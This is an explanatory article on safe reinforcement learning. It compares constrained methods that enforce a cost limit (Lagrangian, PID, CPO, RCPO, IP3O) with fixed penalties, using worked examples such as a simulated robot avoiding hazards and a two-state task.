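# Constrained and unconstrained safety in reinforcement learning: why a method can be safe without enforcing a cost limit

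## What do "safe" and "constrained" mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. The score usually measures how well the agent does its task, and an agent that pursues only the score will sometimes do dangerous things, both during and after training. Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent this. Constrained methods, a common approach, record unsafe events in a second signal, called the cost, and limit how much cost the agent may accumulate. Many other methods set no such limit, and some of them still keep agents out of danger.

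### A robot crossing a room

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks. In one such task, a small wheeled robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a room, and a dangerous patch of floor is in the way. The hazards are circles on the floor, and the robot can physically drive through them.

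At every time step the robot is in a state, which includes its position, its speed and anything else that affects what happens next. It takes an action, such as turning or driving forward, then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy, written π, is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. It is often a neural network, and it may be random, for instance turning left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time in the same state. One run from start to finish is an episode. Textbooks call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

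The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay, so that the average return of a policy is

J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward at the start and E stands for the average over many episodes.

Suppose the only reward is 10 points for reaching the goal. The straight route reaches the goal at step 10 but is inside the hazard at steps 5, 6 and 7. A detour avoids the hazard and reaches the goal at step 16. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.04 for the straight route and 10 × 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 8.51 for the detour. A well-trained agent therefore drives through the hazard. The algorithm has worked correctly, since the reward doesn't include the hazard.

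Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate cost, here 1 for every step inside the hazard and 0 otherwise. Write J_c(π) for the average total cost of an episode. The designer picks a cost limit, d, and the problem becomes

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A policy whose cost is within the limit is feasible. A problem may have several costs, such as one for collisions and one for battery use, each with its own limit. The standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and the definition has hardly changed since. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same J_r, J_c and d. Papers differ on discounting. That one discounts the cost like the reward, while Ray and colleagues sum it without discounting over episodes of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25. The choice matters because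 discounting with γ = 0.99 makes a step inside a hazard at time 500 count for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

In the example room, with cost at full weight, the straight route costs 3 and the detour costs 0. The best feasible policy is the detour if d is 0 and the straight route if d is 3. If d is 1.5 and these are the only two routes, the best policy picks one at random with equal probability at the start of each trip, for an average cost of exactly 1.5 and a return of 8.78. More generally, Altman proved that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to randomise, as recounted in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025). *ProSh* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which the best policy within the limit takes a costly action half the time. A safety filter, which blocks unsafe actions,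 would rule that action out, so the agent would never find this policy.

### What "safe" can mean

The reinforcement learning literature defines "safe" in many ways. A robot that drives through danger on half its trips may count as safe under some of these definitions, though few people would call it safe.

In the most literal sense, an agent is safe if it never enters a state that the designer has marked as unsafe. To achieve this, the agent must also avoid what Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call irrecoverable states. An irrecoverable state is not itself a violation, but every course of action from it leads to one. Their example is a car speeding towards a pedestrian that has not hit anyone yet but cannot stop in time even with full braking. The designer usually cannot list these states in advance.

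A cost limit is less strict. With a limit of 25, a Safety Gym robot could spend 25 steps inside hazards in every episode and still meet it.

Other work aims to keep the probability of a disaster, such as a spacecraft crashing on landing, below some small number. This is the same as limiting the average cost if a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, because the total cost is then always 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of a crash. The two limits differ when costs can add up over an episode. For example, an average of 10 hazard steps per episode may mean 10 steps in every episode, or 1,000 steps in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest.

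In another tradition, an agent is safe if it can always get back from any state it reaches, which a helicopter cannot do after a crash. Ray and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a definition of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as a kitchen robot boiling an egg, along with bad ones.

Safety can also mean acting the way people want. Researchers who use this meaning often learn a reward from human judgements, on the grounds that hand-written objectives leave things out. They object that constrained methods still need someone to write the cost function, so a cost limit only moves the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost can be learned from people's judgements too. They also conjecture that a learned cost would carry over better to new tasks, since "do not strike a human" applies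 whatever the robot is building. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, because the costs in Safety Gym are all hand-written.

Some authors also equate safety with low variance in the return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a counterexample set in a grid world with error states and goal states. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible gets consistently bad returns, but their variance is no higher than under a policy that heads for the goals.

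All these definitions leave open when the agent has to be safe. García and Fernández define the field broadly, as learning policies with a high return in problems where it matters to perform reasonably "and/or" respect safety constraints, during learning "and/or" deployment. In their survey, most methods that changed the objective aimed only at a safe policy at the end of learning, with little concern for what happened before then. Ten years later, Kushwaha and colleagues require constraints to hold during both training and deployment.

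The gap between the two can be large. Safety Gym's simpler robots train for ten million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 per 1,000 steps throughout would include 250,000 steps inside hazards. Those steps harm nobody in a simulator, but on a real machine they might be intolerable, however good the final policy. Part of the problem is that an agent with no outside knowledge has to enter a hazard to learn that it is bad. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data avoids this, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because the agent does not interact with the real environment during training. The finished policy still has to be safe when it is deployed there.

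### Problem, algorithm and behaviour

"Constrained" is ambiguous in a different way. It can describe the problem as the designer states it, the algorithm that searches for a policy, or the resulting behaviour. Wachi and colleagues separate the problem from the algorithm, with the designer first writing down a constraint and then choosing a method to satisfy it. Behaviour is a separate, third sense because it may not match either the stated problem or the algorithm.

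A constrained algorithm compares the policy's cost with a limit and changes the policy until its cost is within the limit. An unconstrained algorithm optimises one objective without a cost limit, though that objective may still discourage unsafe behaviour.

An unconstrained algorithm can solve a constrained problem. In the room example, subtracting 1 point from the reward for each step inside the hazard lowers the straight route's return from 9.04 to 6.22 and leaves the detour's at 8.51. Any ordinary algorithm that finds the best policy now takes the detour, which solves the constrained problem with d = 0 even though the algorithm was never given d. Thomas and colleagues use the same approach in SMBPO, an algorithm that attaches a heavy penalty to unsafe states and uses a learned model of the robot's dynamics to look a few steps ahead. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough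 penalty makes the best policy avoid unsafe states. On four simulated robots, SMBPO matched or beat the return of four other safe-learning methods, two of which used a constraint, with a fraction of the violations. The comparison does not show that penalties work better than constraints, because none of the other methods had a learned model to look ahead with, and that may account for much of the difference.

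A constrained method can use an unconstrained algorithm to learn its policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common practice of running an ordinary algorithm on the reward minus λ times the cost, while a separate update adjusts the weight λ. The method as a whole is constrained because the update to λ depends on how the cost compares with the limit.

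A constrained algorithm can also produce unsafe behaviour. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep cost within the limit at every policy update. Ray and colleagues ran it on 18 Safety Gym tasks and measured how far its final cost exceeded the limit. They then divided this excess by that of PPO, a standard algorithm they trained on reward alone. CPO scored 0.593, so its excess was well over half of PPO's. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, it scored 1.065, exceeding the limit by more than PPO did, even though PPO had no information about cost. Two other constrained methods, which adjust a λ as described above, scored below 0.03 across the 18 tasks.

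Ray and colleagues, who include Achiam, the lead author of the original 2017 CPO paper, attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and note that it contradicts that paper. They had left out one component of the original, a learned predictor of failures, and had tuned the settings by hand, so their results are evidence against this version of CPO more than against the idea behind it. Still, the algorithm included a cost limit, and the learned behaviour exceeded it. Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training or after convergence, and they list neither for CPO.

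An agent can also behave safely by luck. If the straight line to the goal misses the hazard, an agent trained only on the reward will have a cost of zero. Ray and colleagues included PPO partly to rule this out, and it did, because PPO earned high returns by taking unsafe actions.

### The 2015 taxonomy

García and Fernández's classification of safe reinforcement learning methods, the best known in the field, groups them by what they change. One family changes the optimisation criterion, the quantity that the agent tries to maximise. The other keeps the criterion and changes exploration, the way the agent tries things out while it learns. Setting a cost limit is one of several approaches in this classification.

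| Family | Group | What the method does | In the example room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation criterion | Worst case | Maximises the return of the worst outcome | Picks the route whose worst trip is least bad |
| Optimisation criterion | Risk-sensitive | Balances return against a measure of risk | Subtracts points for the chance of entering the hazard |
| Optimisation criterion | Constrained | Maximises return within set bounds | Allows at most d hazard steps per trip on average |
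| Optimisation criterion | Other | Borrows risk measures from finance | Judges a route by the return that 95% of trips exceed |
| Exploration process | External knowledge | Uses prior knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice | A person steers the robot round the hazard |
| Exploration process | Risk-directed exploration | Lets a risk measure guide which actions to try | The robot tries unpredictable stretches of floor less often |

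An example from a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger shows how much the criterion matters. One policy has an average return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another returns 310 every time (both also earn a small identical term). Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first because its average is one point higher, whereas the worst-case criterion picks the second. The worst-case criterion is pessimistic, however, because it gives full weight to disasters that may never happen.

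In this scheme, a fixed penalty for danger is closely related to a cost limit because both change the objective. Subtracting a weight times the probability of ending in an error state counts as risk-sensitive, and bounding that probability counts as constrained. The survey's "constrained" category is also broader than CMDPs with a safety cost, since several of its examples bound the return itself or its variance. García and Fernández doubt that such bounds suit most risky tasks, and Ray and colleagues reject them outright because the bounds confuse doing the task well with doing it safely.

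The survey acknowledges that the boundaries between its categories are not sharp. It says the constrained criterion "might be considered within the second category", since the agent still maximises the expected return, but places it in the first because it considers adding constraints enough of a change. It notes that any change to the objective also alters exploration.

### Different authors, different words

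The two families are still in use. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) places CMDPs in the changed-criterion family and shielding, a form of safety filter, in the changed-exploration family. Other papers have revised the division. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) renames the families "reward shaping" and "safe exploration" and places CMDPs under reward shaping, which is confusing because a CMDP is meant to keep the cost out of the reward. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) argues that the old division no longer fits the field and gives constrained MDPs their own group.

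The term "constrained" has both narrow and very broad uses. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) treats constrained reinforcement learning as one approach within safe reinforcement learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nearly equates the two, since it describes a CMDP with a bound on expected cost as the traditional way to state a safe learning problem. Ray and colleagues take what they call a broad view, and the work they cite on satisfying constraints includes methods where a layer corrects the agent's actions or a human overrides them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a shield as "constraining the learning agent" to safe policies, although the agent behind the shield only maximises reward.

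Wachi and colleagues use "constrained" most broadly. Their table of constrained methods includes several filters that correct actions, along with CPO, which has a cost limit, and SMBPO, which uses only a penalty. This grouping is consistent because they sort methods by the problem each one addresses, and all of these problems include a safety constraint. But readers can't tell from the label whether a method ever measures its cost against a limit, so they have to check the algorithm.

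## How does a constrained algorithm enforce a cost limit?

Most constrained algorithms enforce the limit through an adjustable weight λ on cost. They raise λ while the measured cost is above the limit d and lower it while the cost is below. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, so researchers call these methods Lagrangian. CPO, the main alternative, solves a small constrained optimization problem at every policy update.

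### From a limit to a price

A Lagrangian method replaces "maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d" with

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

We can see why the answer is the same by treating λ as the choice of an opponent who sees the policy and then makes the total as low as possible. If the policy's cost is above d, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers the total without limit. If the cost is within d, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves the return J_r. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return.

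Algorithms work in the opposite order, improving the policy with λ fixed and then adjusting λ. While λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning on the reward minus λ times the cost. In many optimisation problems, swapping the order of max and min changes the answer, and the difference is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for CMDPs, provided that the agent can use any random rule for choosing actions.

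### One training cycle

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the cycle as a loop. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the program records the reward and cost of every step. Averaging the total cost per episode gives an estimate of J_c. The program then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c − d))

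Here K is a step size, and the max stops λ from going negative, which would pay the agent for incurring cost. Finally, the program moves the policy's parameters in the direction

(∇J_r − λ∇J_c) / (1 + λ)

where ∇J_r and ∇J_c, the gradients, point in the directions that raise the return and the cost fastest. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from causing a huge, destabilising step. Stooke and colleagues also train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because a single prediction of their weighted sum goes out of date whenever λ moves.

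Suppose that d is 25, λ starts at 0 and K is 0.02. In the first batch the robot spends an average of 60 steps per episode inside hazards, 35 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.02 × 35 = 0.7. Cost now has 41% of the weight in the policy update and reward has 59%. The second batch averages 45 steps, which adds 0.4 and brings λ to 1.1. The third averages 20, which is 5 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 to 1.0. The robot is now within the limit, but cost still has 50% of the weight. If the average stayed at 20, λ would take ten more batches to return to zero.

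The right size for λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, λ has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and a step size that suited the original rewards will change λ too slowly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. In a simple navigation task, learning then looked nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

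### Why the cost overshoots

λ is a running total of past excess cost, except that it can't fall below zero. Control engineers call this integral control, and they know it tends to oscillate. λ grows for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, when the agent needs less pressure. As the cost keeps falling, λ starts to fall too, and it reaches its lowest point just as the cost rises past the limit again. λ therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, and saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

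John Platt and Alan Barr had worked out the mathematics in 1988. If training runs in continuous time and the aim is to hold the cost exactly at the limit, the parameters θ obey

θ″ + Aθ′ + K·g·∇g = 0

where g = J_c − d is the excess cost, the primes are rates of change over training, and A is a matrix that depends on how the reward and cost curve. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters towards the limit, and the middle term is friction. If there is friction in every direction, the system eventually settles at the limit, but with weak friction it swings past many times first.

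A settled multiplier can also become wrong when the agent learns something new. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated "ant" robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. Under a Lagrangian method, the robot stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier λ was too low for a robot that could run. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce the return.

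A larger step size K makes λ react faster. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, increasing K shrank the oscillations until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. Cost estimates are noisy, and with a large K the noise made λ swing between extremes, so the agent had little chance to improve steadily at its task.

How much the oscillation matters depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. If it limits wear on a robot's joints, some overshoot during training may be acceptable. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) considers a limit that marks the safety margin before a catastrophe that must never happen, and concludes that oscillation rules out the standard Lagrangian method in that case.

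### Damping the multiplier

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, a standard technique in industrial control. It computes the multiplier as

λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·I + K_D·D)

where g is the current excess, I is the running total of excess (never below zero) and D is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the standard method. The table applies the proportional term to the earlier example, with K_P and K_I both 0.02, K_D at zero and the same measured costs.

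| Cycle | Measured cost | Excess over 25 | λ, standard | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The proportional term makes λ jump as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and drop as soon as the cost falls below it. This term adds friction to the spring equation. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, which the standard method cannot do.

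On a hard task with the four-legged robot, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. This thousandfold range is useful because designers rarely know a good value in advance. The proportional term also lowered the total excess cost over training in all four tasks that Stooke and colleagues compared this way. In a further test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

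Later results are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), cutting K_D from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from 51% to 99.8% on a task where a simulated car pushes an object. On a second task, the rate was above 99% at every value tried. *LOCU* (2026) used several limits at once and found that PID kept costs steadily near them only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_I around 0.001. All three papers propose rival methods, so there was less incentive to tune PID well. Still, they suggest that PID's tolerance for different settings in the 2020 experiments does not carry over to every task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)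 still describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, take the idea of an immediate response further. Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, keeps the standard λ and adds a correction whenever the cost is over the limit:

effective λ = λ + α·g / ‖∇g‖²

The length of the gradient, ‖∇g‖, measures how much the cost changes when the parameters change. When the gradient is small, the policy needs a large parameter change to get back within the limit, but that same change would overshoot if the gradient were large. α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove in one update. Without the division by ‖∇g‖², the correction would come from a penalty on the square of the excess, which Achiam shows is equivalent to a proportional term. CSPO is therefore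 close to proportional control with a strength that adapts to the task.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of any method that met the limit, though some margins were small. On one of them, it scored 10.15 against 9.05 for a standard Lagrangian method, with overlapping error ranges. On the HalfCheetah running task, PID had a return of 2,798 and CSPO 2,008, and both met the limit. CSPO is also cautious by design where the cost responds sharply. A simulated humanoid took about 6 training epochs to get back within the limit from such places, compared with about 2 where the cost responded weakly. The method still needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used an α of 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation, although they also offer a version that sets α automatically.

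### Penalties that depend on a limit

Some constrained methods can look unconstrained if you see only the agent's reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives the agent a reward of r − λc at each step and trains it with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the return. This would be a fixed penalty if λ were frozen, but RCPO adjusts λ in a slower loop, according to whether the cost of whole episodes is within the limit.

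The penalty and the limit can apply to different quantities. A critic learns by linking the value of each state to the value of the next, so it needs a cost that adds up step by step with discounting. But designers may want to limit something else, such as a robot's average torque (the turning force of its motors). RCPO uses the discounted cost of each step to guide the policy, and it sets λ using the quantity the designer wants to limit.

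Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots, with average torque limited to 25% to reduce motor wear. Three robots finished within the limit, at 24%, 24.3% and 15.2%. The other three finished slightly over it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. The paper describes the results as feasible or nearly so, which is fair when the concern is motor wear. The robot at 15.2% left almost two-fifths of its allowance unused and may have given up some return.

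IP3O, short for incrementally penalised proximal policy optimisation, reverses the arrangement by fixing the weight and building the limit into the shape of the penalty. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add η·f(g) to the quantity that training minimises, where η is a fixed weight, g is again the excess cost and

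f(g) = g if g ≥ 0, and α(exp(g/α) − 1) if g < 0

IP3O adds η to the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit d. Below the limit, the agent earns a small bonus for staying clear of it, but the bonus levels off so that extreme caution brings no further gain. The pressure to reduce cost therefore builds before the agent reaches the limit. The method counts as constrained because this pressure depends on how the cost compares with d. It keeps no running total, so it avoids the lag that makes λ oscillate.

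The designer has to choose η. Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem if η is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, which nobody knows beforehand. Even then, the two solutions probably don't match exactly. The pressure at the limit is still η, so if η is larger than the optimal multiplier, the policy should settle slightly below the limit, where the pressure has dropped to the strength needed. With α at 0.5 and η ten times too large, the policy would settle only about 1.2 units below a limit of 25.

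In tests on three groups of simulated tasks, IP3O had the lowest violations overall in two groups and was slightly behind the best method in the third. In the third group, where α was only 0.1, the agent often exceeded the limit while earning high rewards. Varying α on two running robots showed the same trade-off between reward and violations, so how firmly IP3O enforces the limit depends partly on α, which is a separate setting from the limit.

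### Solving for the multiplier at every update

CPO also uses a multiplier, λ, but computes it from scratch at each update, so earlier values don't cause it to lag. In each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit d.

The second condition keeps the new policy within a trust region around the current one. All the data come from the current policy, so predictions about a very different policy would be unreliable. CPO measures the distance between the two policies by their KL divergence, averaged over the states the agent visits, and this distance may not exceed a small number δ. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

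Solving this problem exactly is too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore treats the return and cost as straight-line functions of the change in parameters, s, and the distance as a quadratic one:

maximise ∇J_r·s subject to (J_c − d) + ∇J_c·s ≤ 0 and ½ sᵀHs ≤ δ

The matrix H describes how quickly the agent's action probabilities change with its parameters. With a single cost, a formula gives the exact solution to this problem. Because the straight lines are approximations, CPO then checks the proposed step against its data and shortens it until the estimated cost and distance are acceptable.

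Sometimes the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no step inside the trust region is predicted to bring it back within the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, moving as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly one update can go wrong. If CPO solved its problem exactly, before the straight-line approximation, the new policy's cost would satisfy

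J_c ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. The bound tightens as the trust region shrinks, but the (1 − γ)² makes it very loose for far-sighted agents. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of about 140. A cost of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted total of only 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. The authors also derived an update that would keep the cost within the limit every time, but its steps are too small to be practical.

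In the original experiments, CPO did much better than its bound. It brought the cost almost straight to the limit in every task and held it there, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often over- or under-corrected. One reason was a failure predictor, which the later Safety Gym tests left out. It added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, which gave the agent a safety margin. This margin almost eliminated the problems caused by CPO's approximation errors, though the agent was nearly within the limit even without it. CPO did worse on the harder Safety Gym tasks, and Achiam writes that finding its limits there led to the work on PID.

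### What the proofs promise

Lagrangian methods usually guarantee that the average cost will be within the limit once training has converged. Policies used during training may still exceed the limit, and so may any single episode.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy, though not necessarily the best one. Their central assumption is that if no small change to a policy can reduce its cost, the cost is already within the limit. This is plausible for torque, because a robot can always reduce its torque to zero. It is much less certain when a robot has to learn a complicated manoeuvre to avoid a hazard, since training could get stuck at a clumsy policy that no small change improves. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumption fails, RCPO may settle on an infeasible policy. The limit would then act only as a regulariser, a term that discourages cost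 without capping it.

The proof also requires the step size for λ to shrink towards zero relative to the step size for the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each new value of λ. In the paper's robot experiments, the step size for λ shrank by at most about 0.1% over a whole run. The guarantee for CSPO is weaker still. If the functions are smooth and the gradients are bounded, training approaches a point where the excess cost is below a tolerance and small changes bring almost no improvement. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on the number of updates by 64.

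*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* claims that Lagrangian training will reach the optimal policy given unlimited data, and cites the zero-duality-gap result in support. That result is narrower. It shows that the penalized problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal value, but not that an algorithm can find the best policy for each penalty weight λ. For policies with parameters, such as neural networks, it holds only approximately, and only if they can represent almost any distribution over actions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* acknowledges that the networks in common use cannot, since they typically output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot steer hard left half the time and hard right the other half, because the average of the two is straight ahead. Even with the optimal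 λ, training may not produce a policy within the cost limit, because a policy over the limit can score exactly as well as one within it.

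## Can a single reward do the work of a constraint?

A penalty whose weight λ stays fixed throughout training can usually keep an agent's average cost within a limit, but it may miss the best policy that the limit allows. What it can achieve depends partly on what rewards can express. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If Sutton is right, a suitable reward could replace any cost limit.

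### An example with two states

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, examines this idea with a two-state task. In the left state, the agent can stay or move right. In the right state, it can only stay. The reward is 0 for staying left and 1 for moving right or staying right. Szepesvári adds a second reward whose average must be at least 0. Reversing its sign turns it into a cost with a limit d of 0. Moving right costs 1, staying left costs 0, and staying right costs −1, which works as a credit. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

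Suppose that 75% of episodes start on the left, and that the agent stays there with probability p. Then

J_r = 0.25 + 0.75(1 − p)

J_c = −0.25 + 0.75(1 − p)

The cost is within the limit when p is at least 2/3. The return falls as p rises, so the best feasible policy stays left with probability 2/3, which gives a return of 0.5.

An agent with a fixed penalty instead maximises

J_r − λJ_c = 0.25(1 + λ) + 0.75(1 − λ)(1 − p)

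The optimal policy depends only on the sign of (1 − λ). The agent should always move right if λ is below 1 and always stay left if λ is above 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Best policy | Return | Cost (limit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always move right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 1 | Every policy ties | 0.25 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| Above 1 | Always stay left | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| None (constrained problem) | Stay left with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 |

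At the optimal multiplier, which is 1 here, every policy has a penalised score of 0.5, including the policy of always moving right, which breaks the limit. An ordinary algorithm therefore cannot use the score to single out 2/3. A penalty above 1 gives a feasible policy, but with half the return of the best feasible policy. So a fixed penalty can still find a feasible policy when it fails to find the best one.

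Such ties also arise in other tasks. In any task with finitely many states and actions, every reward function has at least one best policy that is deterministic (it never chooses at random). If the constrained problem has only random solutions, any reward that makes one of them optimal must also make some deterministic policy optimal, and that policy does not solve the constrained problem. The best action under a cost limit can also depend on where episodes tend to start, whereas the best action for a given reward does not. In this example, the agent would have to stay on the left with probability 8/9 if 90% of episodes started there, but it could always move right if only half did.

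This matters less if the designer doesn't want a random policy. Szepesvári points out that random behaviour is hard to justify in applications such as driving, because it makes decisions hard to explain and hard to hold anyone accountable for. In this example, staying left is the best feasible deterministic policy, and any λ above 1 yields it. The randomness is also limited, because with one cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

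An adjustable λ can do better than a fixed one because it responds to the policy. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Always playing rock breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, as does every other strategy, but it loses to an opponent who can change strategy. Similarly, always moving right is as good as any other policy while λ stays at 1, but it makes an adjustable λ rise.

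Even so, the adjustment may not converge. Szepesvári simulated a simpler task with one state and two actions, updating either λ or the policy more slowly than the other. In each case, only the slower one converged. When λ was slower, the policy kept swinging between always choosing one action and always choosing the other. Tessler and colleagues' RCPO updates λ more slowly, as do nearly all the constrained algorithms with two update speeds that Szepesvári had seen. He recommends updating the policy more slowly instead, but knows of no complete proof that this works.

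With several requirements, a fixed weighting may not even guarantee a policy that meets them all. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves at random, with equal probability, is optimal and puts the agent in each place a third of the time. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always leaves the base for the same region, so it eventually neglects the other. For any fixed weights on the three places, at least one of these deterministic policies maximizes the weighted reward.

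To address this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the multipliers part of the state and keep updating them after training. When the agent visits a region too rarely, that region's weight rises until the agent goes there. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's behaviour then meets every requirement in the long run, with a return close to the best possible. The proof covers the agent's behaviour while the multipliers keep changing, so the designer can't stop the updates and keep the latest policy.

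### How much cost can remain under a penalty

With a single cost, a large enough λ always brings the cost close to the lowest possible value. Let π_λ be a policy that maximises J_r − λJ_c, and let π_min be a policy with the lowest achievable cost, C_min. Since π_λ has the best penalised score, it scores at least as well as π_min:

J_r(π_λ) − λJ_c(π_λ) ≥ J_r(π_min) − λC_min

Rearranging gives

J_c(π_λ) − C_min ≤ (J_r(π_λ) − J_r(π_min)) / λ ≤ R / λ

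where R is the range of J_r, the difference between the highest and lowest returns of any policy. Doubling λ halves the largest possible excess over C_min.

If d is above C_min, any λ of at least R / (d − C_min) is enough to meet the limit. In the two-state example, R is 0.75 and C_min is −0.25, so a λ of 3 is guaranteed to work, although any λ above 1 also does. For a robot with a limit of 25 hazard steps, returns between 0 and 30, and some policy that avoids all hazards, a λ of 30/25 = 1.2 would be enough. No tighter bound holds in general, because always moving right reaches this one exactly when λ is 1.

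The bound applies to a policy that maximises the penalised return. If training falls short of the best score by e, the bound becomes (R + e) / λ. This shortfall may grow with λ, since a larger penalty makes the scores larger and can make learning harder. Like the guarantees for Lagrangian methods, the bound covers only the average cost of the final policy. If d equals C_min, as it does when there are states the agent can and must always avoid, the bound shows only that the cost is close to the limit.

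A similar argument shows that no other policy has a higher return than π_λ at the same or lower cost. Such a policy would also have a higher penalised score, but π_λ already has the highest. Every fixed penalty therefore solves a constrained problem, the one whose limit equals the cost of π_λ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* calls the two approaches equivalent in this sense. Both trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies whose return cannot rise without a rise in cost. A cost limit lets the designer choose a point on the front directly, whereas with a penalty the designer has to train the agent to find out which point it gives.

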